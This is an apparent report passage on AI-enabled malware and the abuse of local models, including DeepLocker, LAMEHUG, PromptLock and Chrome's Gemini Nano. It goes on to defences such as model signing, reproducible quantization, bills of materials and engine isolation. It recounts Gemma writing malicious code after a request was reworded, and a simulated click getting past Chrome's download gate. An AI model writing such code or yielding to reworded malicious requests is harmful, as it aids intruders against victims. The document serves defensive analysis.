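Malware that waits for a particular victim existed before DeepLocker. The Stuxnet worm, for example, attacked only certain industrial control systems. But such programs normally check for their target in code that an analyst can read. The analyst can also alter the code to skip the check and see what the malware does next.

DeepLocker doesn't store the key that decrypts its ransomware. It derives the key from a neural network's output, and gets the right key only when the right face is in the picture. Replacing the check with a network that only outputs yes or no would also hide the face, but the program would still need a stored key. An analyst could then expose the ransomware by finding that key or forcing the output to yes.

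In a simplified version, the program turns the network's output into 128 bits, by the same method as Apple's NeuralHash, and uses them as the key to decrypt its data. The target's face produces the right key, while other faces produce wrong keys that decrypt the data into nonsense. There are 2¹²⁸ possible keys, far too many to try.

An analyst with the complete program, including the weights, can therefore see that the network takes camera pictures as input, but can't tell whether it responds to a face or something else, whose face it is, or what the encrypted data does. Running the program in an isolated test system doesn't reveal this either, because the target never appears there. According to IBM Research's *DeepLocker* (2018), the summary of a talk at the Black Hat security conference, neither antivirus engines nor such test systems detected the ransomware.

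The key is only as hard to guess as the target, though. There are about 8 billion people (roughly 2³³), far fewer than the 2¹²⁸ possible keys. An analyst who suspected that the target was a politician could run photographs of politicians through the network and try each key it produced. The network also has to produce exactly the same bits for the victim in different lighting and from different angles, or the ransomware stays locked.

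Defenders can still see that the program contains a large block of encrypted data and tries to decrypt it with a neural network's output. Each part could be innocent, since many apps encrypt their models and video software often detects faces, but the combination is more suspicious. Once unlocked, the ransomware also has to encrypt files like any other ransomware. IBM Research therefore recommends monitoring how apps behave across many devices and flagging a new app that does something unexpected. This could protect later victims, but an attack aimed at one person may have no later victims.

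As of 2018, IBM had not seen such malware in real attacks, but said it would not be surprised if somebody was already using it. It declined to say whether any state was using it, according to SecurityWeek's *IBM Researchers Describe “DeepLocker” as a Stealthy, Evasive, Targeted Attack Methodology*.

### Malware that calls a remote model

The best-known later cases use language models, usually to write commands or code while the malware runs. The malware contains a prompt instead of the code that older malware would have included. Where the model runs determines what defenders can see and who can shut it off.

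| Program | Model | Where the model runs | Known use |
|---|---|---|---|
| MalTerminal | GPT-4 | OpenAI's servers | None |
| LAMEHUG, or PROMPTSTEAL | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | Remote servers, through Hugging Face | Attacks on Ukraine |
| PROMPTFLUX | Gemini | Google's servers | Experimental |
| PromptSpy | Gemini | Google's servers | Offered on a fake bank website |
| PromptLock | gpt-oss-20b | A server running Ollama | Academic prototype |
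| QUIETVAULT | Whatever AI command-line tools the victim has | Depends on the tool | Real attacks |

MalTerminal uses GPT-4 to write either ransomware or code that gives an attacker remote control of the computer. The Hacker News (2025) reports that researchers at the security company SentinelOne found no evidence that anyone had deployed it, so it may have been a demonstration or a tool for authorised security tests. It relies on an OpenAI interface that closed in late 2023. TechRadar's *Hackers are using GPT-4 to build a virtual assistant* explains that the program must therefore date from before then, which makes it the earliest known example of its kind.

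LAMEHUG is the clearest case of real use, and in June 2025 Google found the Russian state-backed group APT28 using it against Ukraine. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) describes this as the first time the group had observed malware querying a language model in a live operation. The program arrived as an email attachment posing as an AI image generator, according to Ukraine's computer emergency response team, cited in Splunk's *From Prompt to Payload*. While the victim generated images, the program queried the Qwen model for commands to collect documents and details of the computer, ran them unchecked and sent the results to the attackers. A programmer could easily have written these commands in advance, so leaving them out of the file mainly made the program harder for a scanner to recognise.

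PROMPTFLUX goes further and uses Gemini to rewrite its own source code. But its developer had disabled the function that would install the new version, and Google judged that the program could not yet compromise a device.

PromptSpy, which the security company ESET found in early 2026, uses Gemini only to keep its app open on an Android phone. It sends Gemini a description of what is on the screen and gets back instructions on where to tap. Phones from different manufacturers arrange their screens differently, so this saves the attacker from writing separate instructions for each. The rest of the program, which lets the attacker watch and control the phone, is conventional. According to The Hacker News' *PromptSpy Android Malware Abuses Gemini AI to Automate Recent-Apps Persistence* (2026), the malware gets a key for Gemini's online interface from the attacker's server, so the model isn't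 on the phone. Computer Weekly's *PromptSpy Android malware may exploit Gemini AI* conflicts with this by describing the Gemini service as "onboard". ESET had not seen PromptSpy in its data from customers' devices.

Malware that depends on a commercial model needs a key, a password-like code that identifies the customer, and usually contains the prompt as readable text. Defenders can search for both. *LABScon25 Replay*, by Delamotte and Bernadett-Shapiro, describes how a SentinelOne team searched a year's files on VirusTotal for the patterns that AI providers use in their keys. The team found more than 7,000 files containing over 6,000 different keys. According to Security Affairs' *Researchers expose MalTerminal, an LLM-enabled malware pioneer*, most of the files were harmless programs whose developers had leaked their keys. The team therefore also searched for prompts and used a language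 model to judge which looked malicious. This was how it discovered MalTerminal.

A provider that learns malware is using a key can revoke the key, which cuts the malware off from the model. CLOSEDQUORUM, reported in September 2026, consults DeepSeek, Qwen, Mistral and Gemini, so it can continue if one of these services becomes unavailable, according to TechSpot's *Researchers found malware that uses four different AI chatbots to run itself* (2026).

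### PromptLock and the meaning of "local"

ESET found PromptLock in 2025 and announced it as AI ransomware, but it turned out to be a prototype from researchers at New York University. *Ransomware 3.0* (Raz, Udeshi and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works. The program contains prompts for each stage of an attack and uses them to prompt a model to write the code. If the code fails, the model receives the error and generates new code.

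Reports described PromptLock's model as local because the sample accessed gpt-oss-20b, an open model, through Ollama, a program for running models on one's own hardware. The term can mislead, because in the NYU tests the model ran on a separate machine from the victim's computer. That machine had two large graphics processors and was connected over a local network. The two models tested take up about 14 and 65 gigabytes. An attacker who hosts the model need not worry about an AI provider intervening, but the victim's computer still has to contact the attacker's server.

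Raz and colleagues prepared 30 collections of 200 to 500 files, ten each for a personal computer, a company server and an industrial controller, and planted ten sensitive files in each collection. The 20-billion-parameter and 120-billion-parameter models both listed about 98% of the files. The smaller model identified 63% of the sensitive files on average, and the larger one 69%. Both did much worse on the controller, where the names of important files were less revealing.

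The larger model often refused to write code that would read the contents of sensitive files, and succeeded at this step in only 10% to 40% of runs. The smaller model refused less often and succeeded in at least 90%. However, its encryption code ran in eight cases and was correct in only one, and some such errors could leave even the attacker unable to restore the files. A refusal at one step did not stop the attack, because the program could continue with the file names it already had.

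The attack did not cause the heavy disk activity that defenders often use to recognise ransomware. Raz and colleagues attribute this to the model choosing a few valuable files. The experiment also made it easy to keep disk activity low, because it contained only ten files worth attacking. An attacker who wanted to paralyse a company would have to encrypt far more. The prototype also did not attempt to break into the machine, evade security software or spread to other computers.

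### Using a model that the victim already has

Intruders often use the administration tools and scripting languages already on a victim's computer, a practice called living off the land. These tools are legitimate and usually signed by a trusted vendor, so security software cannot simply block them. Intruders could use a language model installed on the computer in the same way.

*Living Off the LLM* (Oesch, Hutchins and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype built at Oak Ridge National Laboratory that searches a computer for language models the user has installed. The prototype contains descriptions of the functions it needs but not their code. If it finds a model, it asks the model to write the functions one at a time, checks the syntax and runs the result. In the demonstration, a small version of Google's Gemma 3 wrote code that deleted files from another model's training data and restarted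 itself whenever the computer restarted. The paper gives no success rate.

The attacker cannot know in advance which model a computer will have, or whether that model will follow malicious instructions. In one test, Gemma refused an openly malicious request but complied after the researchers reworded it. It readily wrote the individual functions because each looked like routine administration. Oesch and colleagues nevertheless advise organisations to treat a model's safety training as a security feature and to regard models without it as a risk. That seems sensible, but the NYU results suggest that refusals hinder an attack more often than they stop it.

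Malware on a Copilot+ PC, a recent type of PC with an AI processor, would not have to bring its own model, because Microsoft's Phi Silica is already installed. The security company Dreadnode built a prototype with this kind of attack in mind, which Clark (2025) describes in *Import AI 432*. The prototype's model had to find a badly configured Windows service and exploit it to gain administrator rights. It succeeded, but the developer had to write special tools for it and use a much more capable model to improve the prompt. The prototype used Phi-3-mini, and the developer mentions running it on a gaming desktop, so Phi-3-mini seems to have been a stand-in for Phi Silica.

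### Tests on Chrome's model

In *Living off the Local Model* (November 2026), Fleshman and Lucas tested the abuse of a model that a vendor had actually distributed, Chrome's Gemini Nano. Their attacker already has an ordinary user's access to the machine, for instance through phishing, and wants help searching it. The attacker's script, written in a language that comes with the operating system, opens Chrome and sends requests to the model through a web page on the same computer.

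Chrome requires a user to interact with a page before the page can start the first download of the model, but Fleshman and Lucas found that a simulated click met this requirement. They also found a way to avoid the requirement if another Chrome profile on the machine already had the model. They reported both problems to Google, which declined to fix them. That decision fits Chrome's published security policy, under which code already running as the user can do anything the user can.

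The researchers first tested how well the model could find files containing credentials such as passwords and private keys. In a set of 500 files, half with real credentials and half with convincing decoys, it flagged 93% of the files with credentials, but 35% of its flags were wrong. When they replaced the decoys with ordinary source code, only 10% of the flags were wrong.

Fleshman and Lucas think the second result better reflects a real computer, where ordinary files far outnumber decoys. But ordinary files also far outnumber files with credentials. Suppose a laptop has 10,000 text files and 20 contain credentials. If the second test set was also evenly divided, the model wrongly flagged about 10% of the ordinary files. At that rate, it would flag about 1,000 harmless files on the laptop, along with 18 or 19 of the 20 that contain credentials. This would still spare the intruder most of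 the reading, but nearly all the flagged files would be harmless.

Results on other tests were also mixed. The model recognised whether an email contained any personal data fairly well, with a score of 0.92 on a scale where 1 is perfect, but scored only 0.74 on contact details, financial data and government identifiers. Another AI model supplied the answers used for scoring, so these scores partly measure agreement between the two models. The tested model correctly sorted 98% of 250 photographs into ten easily distinguished classes. It chose and filled in the right software function at least 90% of the time when one applied, but invented a call in a quarter of cases when none did.

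Fleshman and Lucas then combined these abilities in a simulated theft. The model had to read a password from an artificial webcam picture, open an encrypted archive, find the one file among five that contained a private key, and copy it to another folder. Given only a general goal, it succeeded in 60% of trials. With a plan written by the researchers and a running checklist, it succeeded in 82% (41 of 50). It copied the wrong file in two of the failures, and in the other seven it misread the password and ran out of permitted steps. The test had only one scenario, and the researchers had built every tool the model needed, so the result is weak evidence of how the model would perform in an intrusion on an unfamiliar machine.

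### What changes for defenders

A company that monitors its network can notice a computer contacting an AI provider for no apparent reason. If the model runs on the computer itself, there is no such traffic, no API key to revoke, and no provider watching for abuse. An intruder can also use the model to sort files on the machine and send out one small file instead of copying gigabytes to study later, so the company is less likely to detect the transfer.

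Security software cannot treat the model file or Chrome as malware, because both are genuine. A valid signature shows who published Chrome but not who is sending requests to its model. Matching model-written code against a fragment from an earlier attack may also fail. In the NYU tests, the code differed every time, even when the prompt was identical.

The script that operates the model, including its prompts, is still the attacker's own code. Windows Defender flagged a larger version of Fleshman and Lucas's script because it could take screenshots and move the mouse, as known attack software does. It did not detect a smaller version written for the simulated theft.

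The two researchers suggest three signs of abuse:

- a script starts Chrome with a separate profile, especially without a visible window;
- Chrome connects to a program on the same computer soon after starting;
- the model's files appear in a profile that never downloaded them.

Developers who run automated website tests could produce the first two signs for legitimate reasons. Fleshman and Lucas have not checked the signs against logs from a working organisation, so the rate of false alarms is unknown. They also ask browser vendors to record which sites use the model and how often, and to show users when it is running.

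For models in general, Oesch and colleagues propose logging prompts and answers, blocking suspicious ones, and raising an alert when a user suddenly requests a lot of code. This could work where every request passes through software that the organisation controls. An intruder who can load the model file into another inference engine would avoid the log. The logs would also contain users' text, which local models are supposed to keep private.

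Watching what the malware does with the model's answers may be more reliable. Raz and colleagues suggest monitoring access to sensitive files and planting decoy files that no legitimate program has reason to open. A decoy file works the same way whether a person, a fixed script or a language model chose to open it. Splunk's *PromptLock PoC Ransomware* also recommends detecting malware by its behaviour, and controlling more tightly which programs can use a local model.

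### Limits and evidence of real use

In all these experiments, the intruder has already got into the machine by other means. A preinstalled model mainly saves the intruder labour, and it cannot read anything that the intruder's own script could not. For a well-formed password file or key, an ordinary text search may be just as good and much faster.

Running the model also takes resources. On Fleshman and Lucas's laptop, Chrome loaded about 3 gigabytes of weights into the graphics processor's memory. Each prompt took about 1.4 seconds on the graphics processor and about 3.7 seconds on the main processor. At one prompt per file, the search of 10,000 files would take almost four hours on the graphics processor and more than ten on the main processor. A user might hear the fan or notice the computer slowing down, though legitimate features cause the same load.

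These limits will probably shrink. Fleshman and Lucas point out that vendors want their models to read and summarise better, and any improvement also helps an intruder. Forrester's *Autonomous Malware Is No Longer Theoretical* describes a laboratory-built worm that uses small open models and its victims' computing power. This is another way to avoid remote AI services, although the attacker then has to supply the model.

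QUIETVAULT, which Google observed in real operations in 2025, is the closest known case to criminals using a model that runs on the victim's own hardware. It steals credentials for software-development services, then uses AI command-line tools already on the victim's machine to search for more secrets. But such tools often send requests to cloud models, so the case does not show that the model ran locally.

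As of late 2026, there appears to be no public report of an intruder using a vendor's preinstalled local model in a real attack. The lack of reports is only weak evidence that it hasn't happened, because such abuse would be hard to notice. It has probably been rare so far, though, because attackers can get better answers elsewhere. LAMEHUG, for example, probably used stolen access codes for its 32-billion-parameter model, which is eight times the size of the largest version of Gemini Nano that Chrome installs.

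## Safeguards for programs that contain models

An intruder who controls a user's account can usually call a local model just as the user can, and few safeguards help at that point. Developers can do more at earlier stages by proving where a model file came from, keeping a record of what they shipped, restricting what the inference engine can reach, and letting outsiders check their work.

### Signing a model

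Model signing attaches a cryptographic signature that shows who published a model and that nobody has changed it since. In June 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, issued a standard format for these signatures. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes the format, and *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), explains how to use it.

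1. The publisher's software computes a hash of every file that belongs to the model, including the weights, the configuration files and the tokenizer, which splits text into the pieces a language model processes.
2. The software lists the files with their hashes and signs the list with the publisher's private key. It stores the signature separately, so the model's own files stay as they were.
3. Before using the model, another program checks the signature and decides whether it trusts the signer.
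4. That program recomputes the hashes of the files on its own disk and compares them with the list. If any hash differs, it should refuse to load the model.

Signing the whole list of files once is safer than signing each file separately, because separate signatures would still be valid if an attacker combined new weights with an old configuration file. The list also lets a program check only the files it needs.

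CoSAI recommends verifying a model after download and again just before loading it. On Hanff's Mac, where other programs could edit Chrome's model file, only the second check would detect a change made after the first. Verification involves hashing the file, which takes longer for larger models. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) describes doing this at every stage as impractical for the largest models, which can exceed a terabyte. Embedded models are much smaller. At an assumed speed of 1 gigabyte per second, hashing Chrome's 4-gigabyte file would take four seconds.

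NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* says the company has signed all the models it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. Kaggle, Google's site for sharing models and datasets, tried signing models automatically on upload. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes this both as a prototype and as an integration, so it is unclear whether Kaggle now signs uploads routinely. Red Hat's *Model Transparency* offers a signing tool as a technology preview. These measures mainly help developers who publish or download models. They protect users of a messaging app only if its developer also makes the app check its model.

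### What a valid signature proves

When Google (2025) announced the first stable version of its signing software, it said users could verify that an application's model was "exactly the model that was created by the developers". This claim covers only the model's origin and integrity. The signature is just as valid if the developers trained the model on poisoned data or started from a public model with a backdoor.

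CoSAI acknowledges that signing a model does not guarantee its performance, fairness or robustness. A publisher can also sign claims about the model, such as a test score, but the signature proves only who made the claim. CoSAI responds that people can stop trusting a publisher who makes false claims, but this helps only after someone discovers the falsehood. CoSAI also says that signing makes publishers immune to claims of negligence. That seems wrong, because a signature on a faulty model would help prove who released it.

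A signature on an old model normally remains valid. An attacker who can replace a model file could install an earlier version with a known weakness, unless the host program also checks that it has the right version.

The signature also has to cover the right files. According to *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026), publishers often sign only some files, such as the weights, and leave out templates and configuration files that people expect to edit. The attack it describes uses those unsigned files. It fails if the publisher signs every file and the program verifies them all when it runs the model. The same check would catch a chat template altered after signing.

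### Checking a converted model

A signature on the original weights does not cover a quantized file made from them. Whoever converts the model can sign the new file, but that signature doesn't prove that the file was converted faithfully from the original. To prove that, someone else has to repeat the conversion and get exactly the same file.

*What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) examined the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face, 198 of which contained model weights. The original weights and any calibration data were available for up to 148 of them. But none of the 198 fully recorded the software environment used to convert the weights to GGUF, partly because the format has no field for it, so nobody could repeat a conversion from the published record without guessing.

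The environment matters because processors can round the same calculation differently. Suppose a processor keeps two significant digits and has to compute 1.1 × 1.3 − 1.4. If it rounds after multiplying, 1.43 becomes 1.4 and the result is 0. If it rounds only after subtracting, the result is 0.03. Many of GGUF's quantization methods search for the best scale for each block of weights. When two scales are almost equally good, a tiny rounding difference can change which one is chosen, which can change the stored integers.

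Liu and Tsai tested four quantization types on an Arm-based Mac and an x86 computer. With the usual settings, three of the four produced different files on the two machines. When they switched off the combined operation, all four produced identical files on both. The model's perplexity, a measure of how poorly it predicts text, was 10.750 with the operation off and 10.744 with it on, a difference that could be due to chance.

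They then tried to reproduce eight published files, all from one publisher. They matched one using only the information on the model pages. When they added the right arithmetic setting and the precision the publisher had chosen for each table of weights, they matched seven files on the x86 computer and five on the Mac.

Some quantization also uses calibration data, which measures how important each weight is when the model processes sample text. Liu and Tsai recalculated these measurements from the publisher's sample text, but none of the 186 entries exactly matched the publisher's. Quantizing with the recalculated values changed 141 of the model's 335 tables. Publishers therefore have to supply the original calibration file as well as the sample text.

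An approximate match between two conversions of a model does not rule out tampering. Liu and Tsai found that an attacker could hide small changes to about 0.2% of the weights among the differences between honest conversions, and their statistical test did not detect a carefully targeted change. An exact match rules out tampering by the person who converted the model, but the trainer could still have designed the original weights to become harmful when quantized.

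### Testing the file that ships

Developers should therefore test the final, quantized file, and run it through the app's own code so that they also catch mistakes in preparing the input. They can estimate how many tests they need. If a filter is wrong about a proportion *p* of pictures, the chance that it makes no mistakes on *n* random pictures is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

A filter that is wrong on 1 in 1,000 pictures has a 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%, chance of making no mistakes on 3,000 pictures. So a perfect result is good evidence that the filter is wrong less than once in 1,000 similar pictures.

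Developers can also give the original and quantized models the same pictures and compare their answers. This reveals damage from the conversion even if nobody has labelled the pictures.

### Bills of materials

A bill of materials is a machine-readable list of a program's components. The two main formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, now have fields for models. SPDX groups these in an "AI profile".

Government cybersecurity agencies have begun to recommend what these lists should contain. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published minimum fields for AI systems in May 2026, following an outline in June 2025. In July, CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), written with 17 partner organisations, updated the minimum fields for all software and added a hash for each component. Following either document is voluntary.

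An auditor of an embedded model needs at least six pieces of information. The G7 guidance has fields that could hold each of them.

| Information | What an auditor can do with it | Suitable G7 fields |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Tell which release a test result applies to | Model version |
| Hash | Confirm that a device has the recorded file | Model hash value and algorithm |
| Source | Identify who made the model and find its documentation | Model producer, identifier and external references |
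| Training lineage | Check whether the model descends from one with a known backdoor | Model description and training properties |
| Engine version | Look up known flaws in the engine | System components |
| Permitted callers | See which apps, websites or extensions can use the model | System data flow |

A useful record for Chrome would need a separate entry for each variant of Gemini Nano and each set of LoRA weights. Google would also have to update the record whenever it changed a model, even if the browser's version stayed the same.

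Public information about models is often too sparse to fill in such a record. In *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) automatically generated bills of materials for 97,940 Hugging Face models with more than 100 downloads each. The tool they used, from the software security organisation OWASP, also scores each record for completeness.

| Category | Points available | Average completeness |
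|---|---|---|
| Required fields | 20 | 100% |
| Information about the record and the model's purpose | 20 | 40% |
| Model identity and licence | 20 | 81.75% |
| Training, limitations and other model documentation | 30 | 19.51% |
| Links to external sources | 10 | 68.02% |

After deductions for missing important fields, the average score was 54.31 out of 100. Even this score is inflated, because the required fields include details, such as a serial number, that the tool can supply itself. The lowest-scoring category contains much of what an auditor most needs, and only 39% of the records named a dataset. The tool also checks only whether a field has an entry, not whether the entry is true.

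Erfan and colleagues studied public model pages, so their results don't show how well the makers of browsers and phone apps document the models they ship. Those companies may have better internal records.

Even if a bill of materials were complete, somebody would still have to act on it. Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Cyber Agencies Issue New SBOMs for AI Guidance* reports that the G7 guidance calls a bill of materials "not sufficient" and recommends connecting it to vulnerability scanners. A scanner could then warn a developer whose app still contains a vulnerable version of llama.cpp. According to the law firm Morgan Lewis (2026), the guidance also covers defences against adversarial examples and prompt injection, though a listed defence may not work.

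### Isolating the engine

A developer can limit the damage from a crafted model file by running the engine in a separate process with fewer permissions than the rest of the app.

For the image filter, the messaging app would prepare the picture and pass its 150,528 numbers to the engine's process, which would return only a score. That process could read the model file but not the user's messages, and it could not use the network. An attacker who took over the engine could falsify scores and see the pictures it processed. To read messages or send anything out, the attacker would need another flaw in the operating system or in the code that receives the score.

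Chrome runs its local language model in a separate process from the web page that calls it, and Firefox also runs its local models in a separate process. Firefox's original engine also ran as WebAssembly, which confines code to its own block of memory. Mozilla has since introduced a native engine, which is faster but lacks that second barrier. Apple's system model also runs outside the apps that call it, so app developers don't control its updates.

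A separate process uses some extra memory and takes time to start. Copying the input usually adds little overhead, since the filter's 150,528 numbers fill only about 0.6 megabytes at four bytes each. The graphics processor is a harder problem because the engine often needs it for speed, so the engine's process must have access to the graphics driver, which may have flaws. Huang and colleagues therefore argue that isolation has to cover the operating system, engine, memory and hardware together. Tsiatsikas and colleagues note that researchers have repeatedly bypassed both software isolation, such as WebAssembly, and TEEs.

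The host program should also limit who can call the engine and check every answer before acting on it. The messaging app should accept only a single number between 0 and 1, and blur the picture if it receives anything else. An extension that creates calendar entries could reject invalid dates and remove links. If a language model can choose actions, the host code can restrict it to a short list and require confirmation before it deletes or sends anything.

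These checks catch malformed answers and forbidden actions. They can't tell that 0.3 is the wrong score for an explicit picture.

### Public logs and access for auditors

A public log of model updates would let outsiders see when a model changed. Sigstore, the signing service used in the Kaggle trial, already keeps a log of signatures. Such logs have a running hash that depends on all earlier entries, so anyone who kept an old copy of the hash can detect whether those entries were later deleted or changed.

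A browser maker could record the hash, version and release date of every model, including the small task-specific ones, in a public log. Users could then check the file on their disk against an official record, which Google's guide to Chrome does not provide. If the browser also refused to load any model missing from the log, the maker could not secretly send one person a different model, and someone who stole the signing key would have to list a malicious model publicly before it would run. Someone would still have to watch the log and test each new model.

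A log would also help an auditor who receives a model under a confidentiality agreement confirm that users' phones run the same model, without exposing its weights. The auditor would compute the model's hash, find it in the log and test the model. If the app checked the same hash each time it loaded the model, the auditor's results would apply to the file on users' phones. The auditor would also need to see the code that checks the hash and the code that uses the model's answers.

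An audit agreement has to protect the auditor's independence as well as the developer's secrets. If the developer could veto publication, users would learn little from the audit.

### The EU Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act makes some security measures mandatory. It covers hardware and software on the EU market that connects, directly or indirectly, to another device or network, according to McCann FitzGerald's *Cyber Resilience Act*. This should include most browsers and messaging apps, whether or not they contain a model.

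Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents by deadlines set out on the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page. If the maker of a photo editor learns at noon on Monday that criminals are using a crafted model file to take over the program, it must send an early warning by noon on Tuesday and a full notification by noon on Thursday. A final report is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available, or within a month for severe incidents.

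The reporting duties also cover older products, even those the manufacturer no longer supports. But manufacturers don't have to search these products for problems, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard.

Most other duties begin on 11 December 2027. Manufacturers will have to assess whether their products comply, declare that they do, and attach the CE mark. They will also have to handle vulnerabilities throughout the support period and, according to Matheson, another law firm, keep the technical documentation for at least ten years. CISA notes that the documentation must include a software bill of materials, but this requirement does not in itself give users or independent auditors a copy.

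Products on the market before that date generally become subject to these other duties only if the manufacturer substantially modifies them afterwards. It is unclear whether replacing a program's model counts as a substantial modification, and which weaknesses of a model count as vulnerabilities. A memory error in the engine clearly does, but it is harder to say whether a filter has a vulnerability if an altered picture can fool it.

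### What each safeguard can stop

Except where noted, each entry in the table applies when the developer has implemented the safeguard correctly and the attacker can't alter the program that enforces it.

| Safeguard | Stops | Hinders | Leaves untouched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature on all model files, checked at loading | Changes to the files by anyone without the signing key | Repackaged apps, because the attacker has to remove the check | Backdoors added before signing, adversarial examples, prompt injection, changes in memory |
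| Exact reproduction of the conversion | Tampering by whoever converted the model | Nothing further | Harmful original weights, including those that turn harmful when quantized |
| Tests of the shipped file | Nothing with certainty | Conversion damage and errors on ordinary inputs | Backdoors with rare triggers |
| Bill of materials | Nothing by itself | Attacks through known engine flaws, reuse of models with known backdoors | Unknown flaws |
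| Engine in a low-privilege process | Nothing with certainty | Model files that exploit the engine | Adversarial examples, prompt injection, backdoors |
| Limits on callers | Calls from websites and extensions without permission | Nothing further | Intruders who already control the user's account |
| Output checks and user confirmation | Malformed answers and forbidden actions | Harm from prompt injection | Wrong answers that look plausible |
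| Public log, checked at loading | Secret use of an unlogged model | Use of a stolen signing key | Harmful models that the developer logs openly |
| Access for independent auditors | Nothing by itself | Concealed purposes and undisclosed errors | Backdoors that auditors cannot detect |
| Encryption, obfuscation and TEEs | Nothing with certainty | Model theft and attacks that need the weights | Prompt injection and backdoors already in the model |
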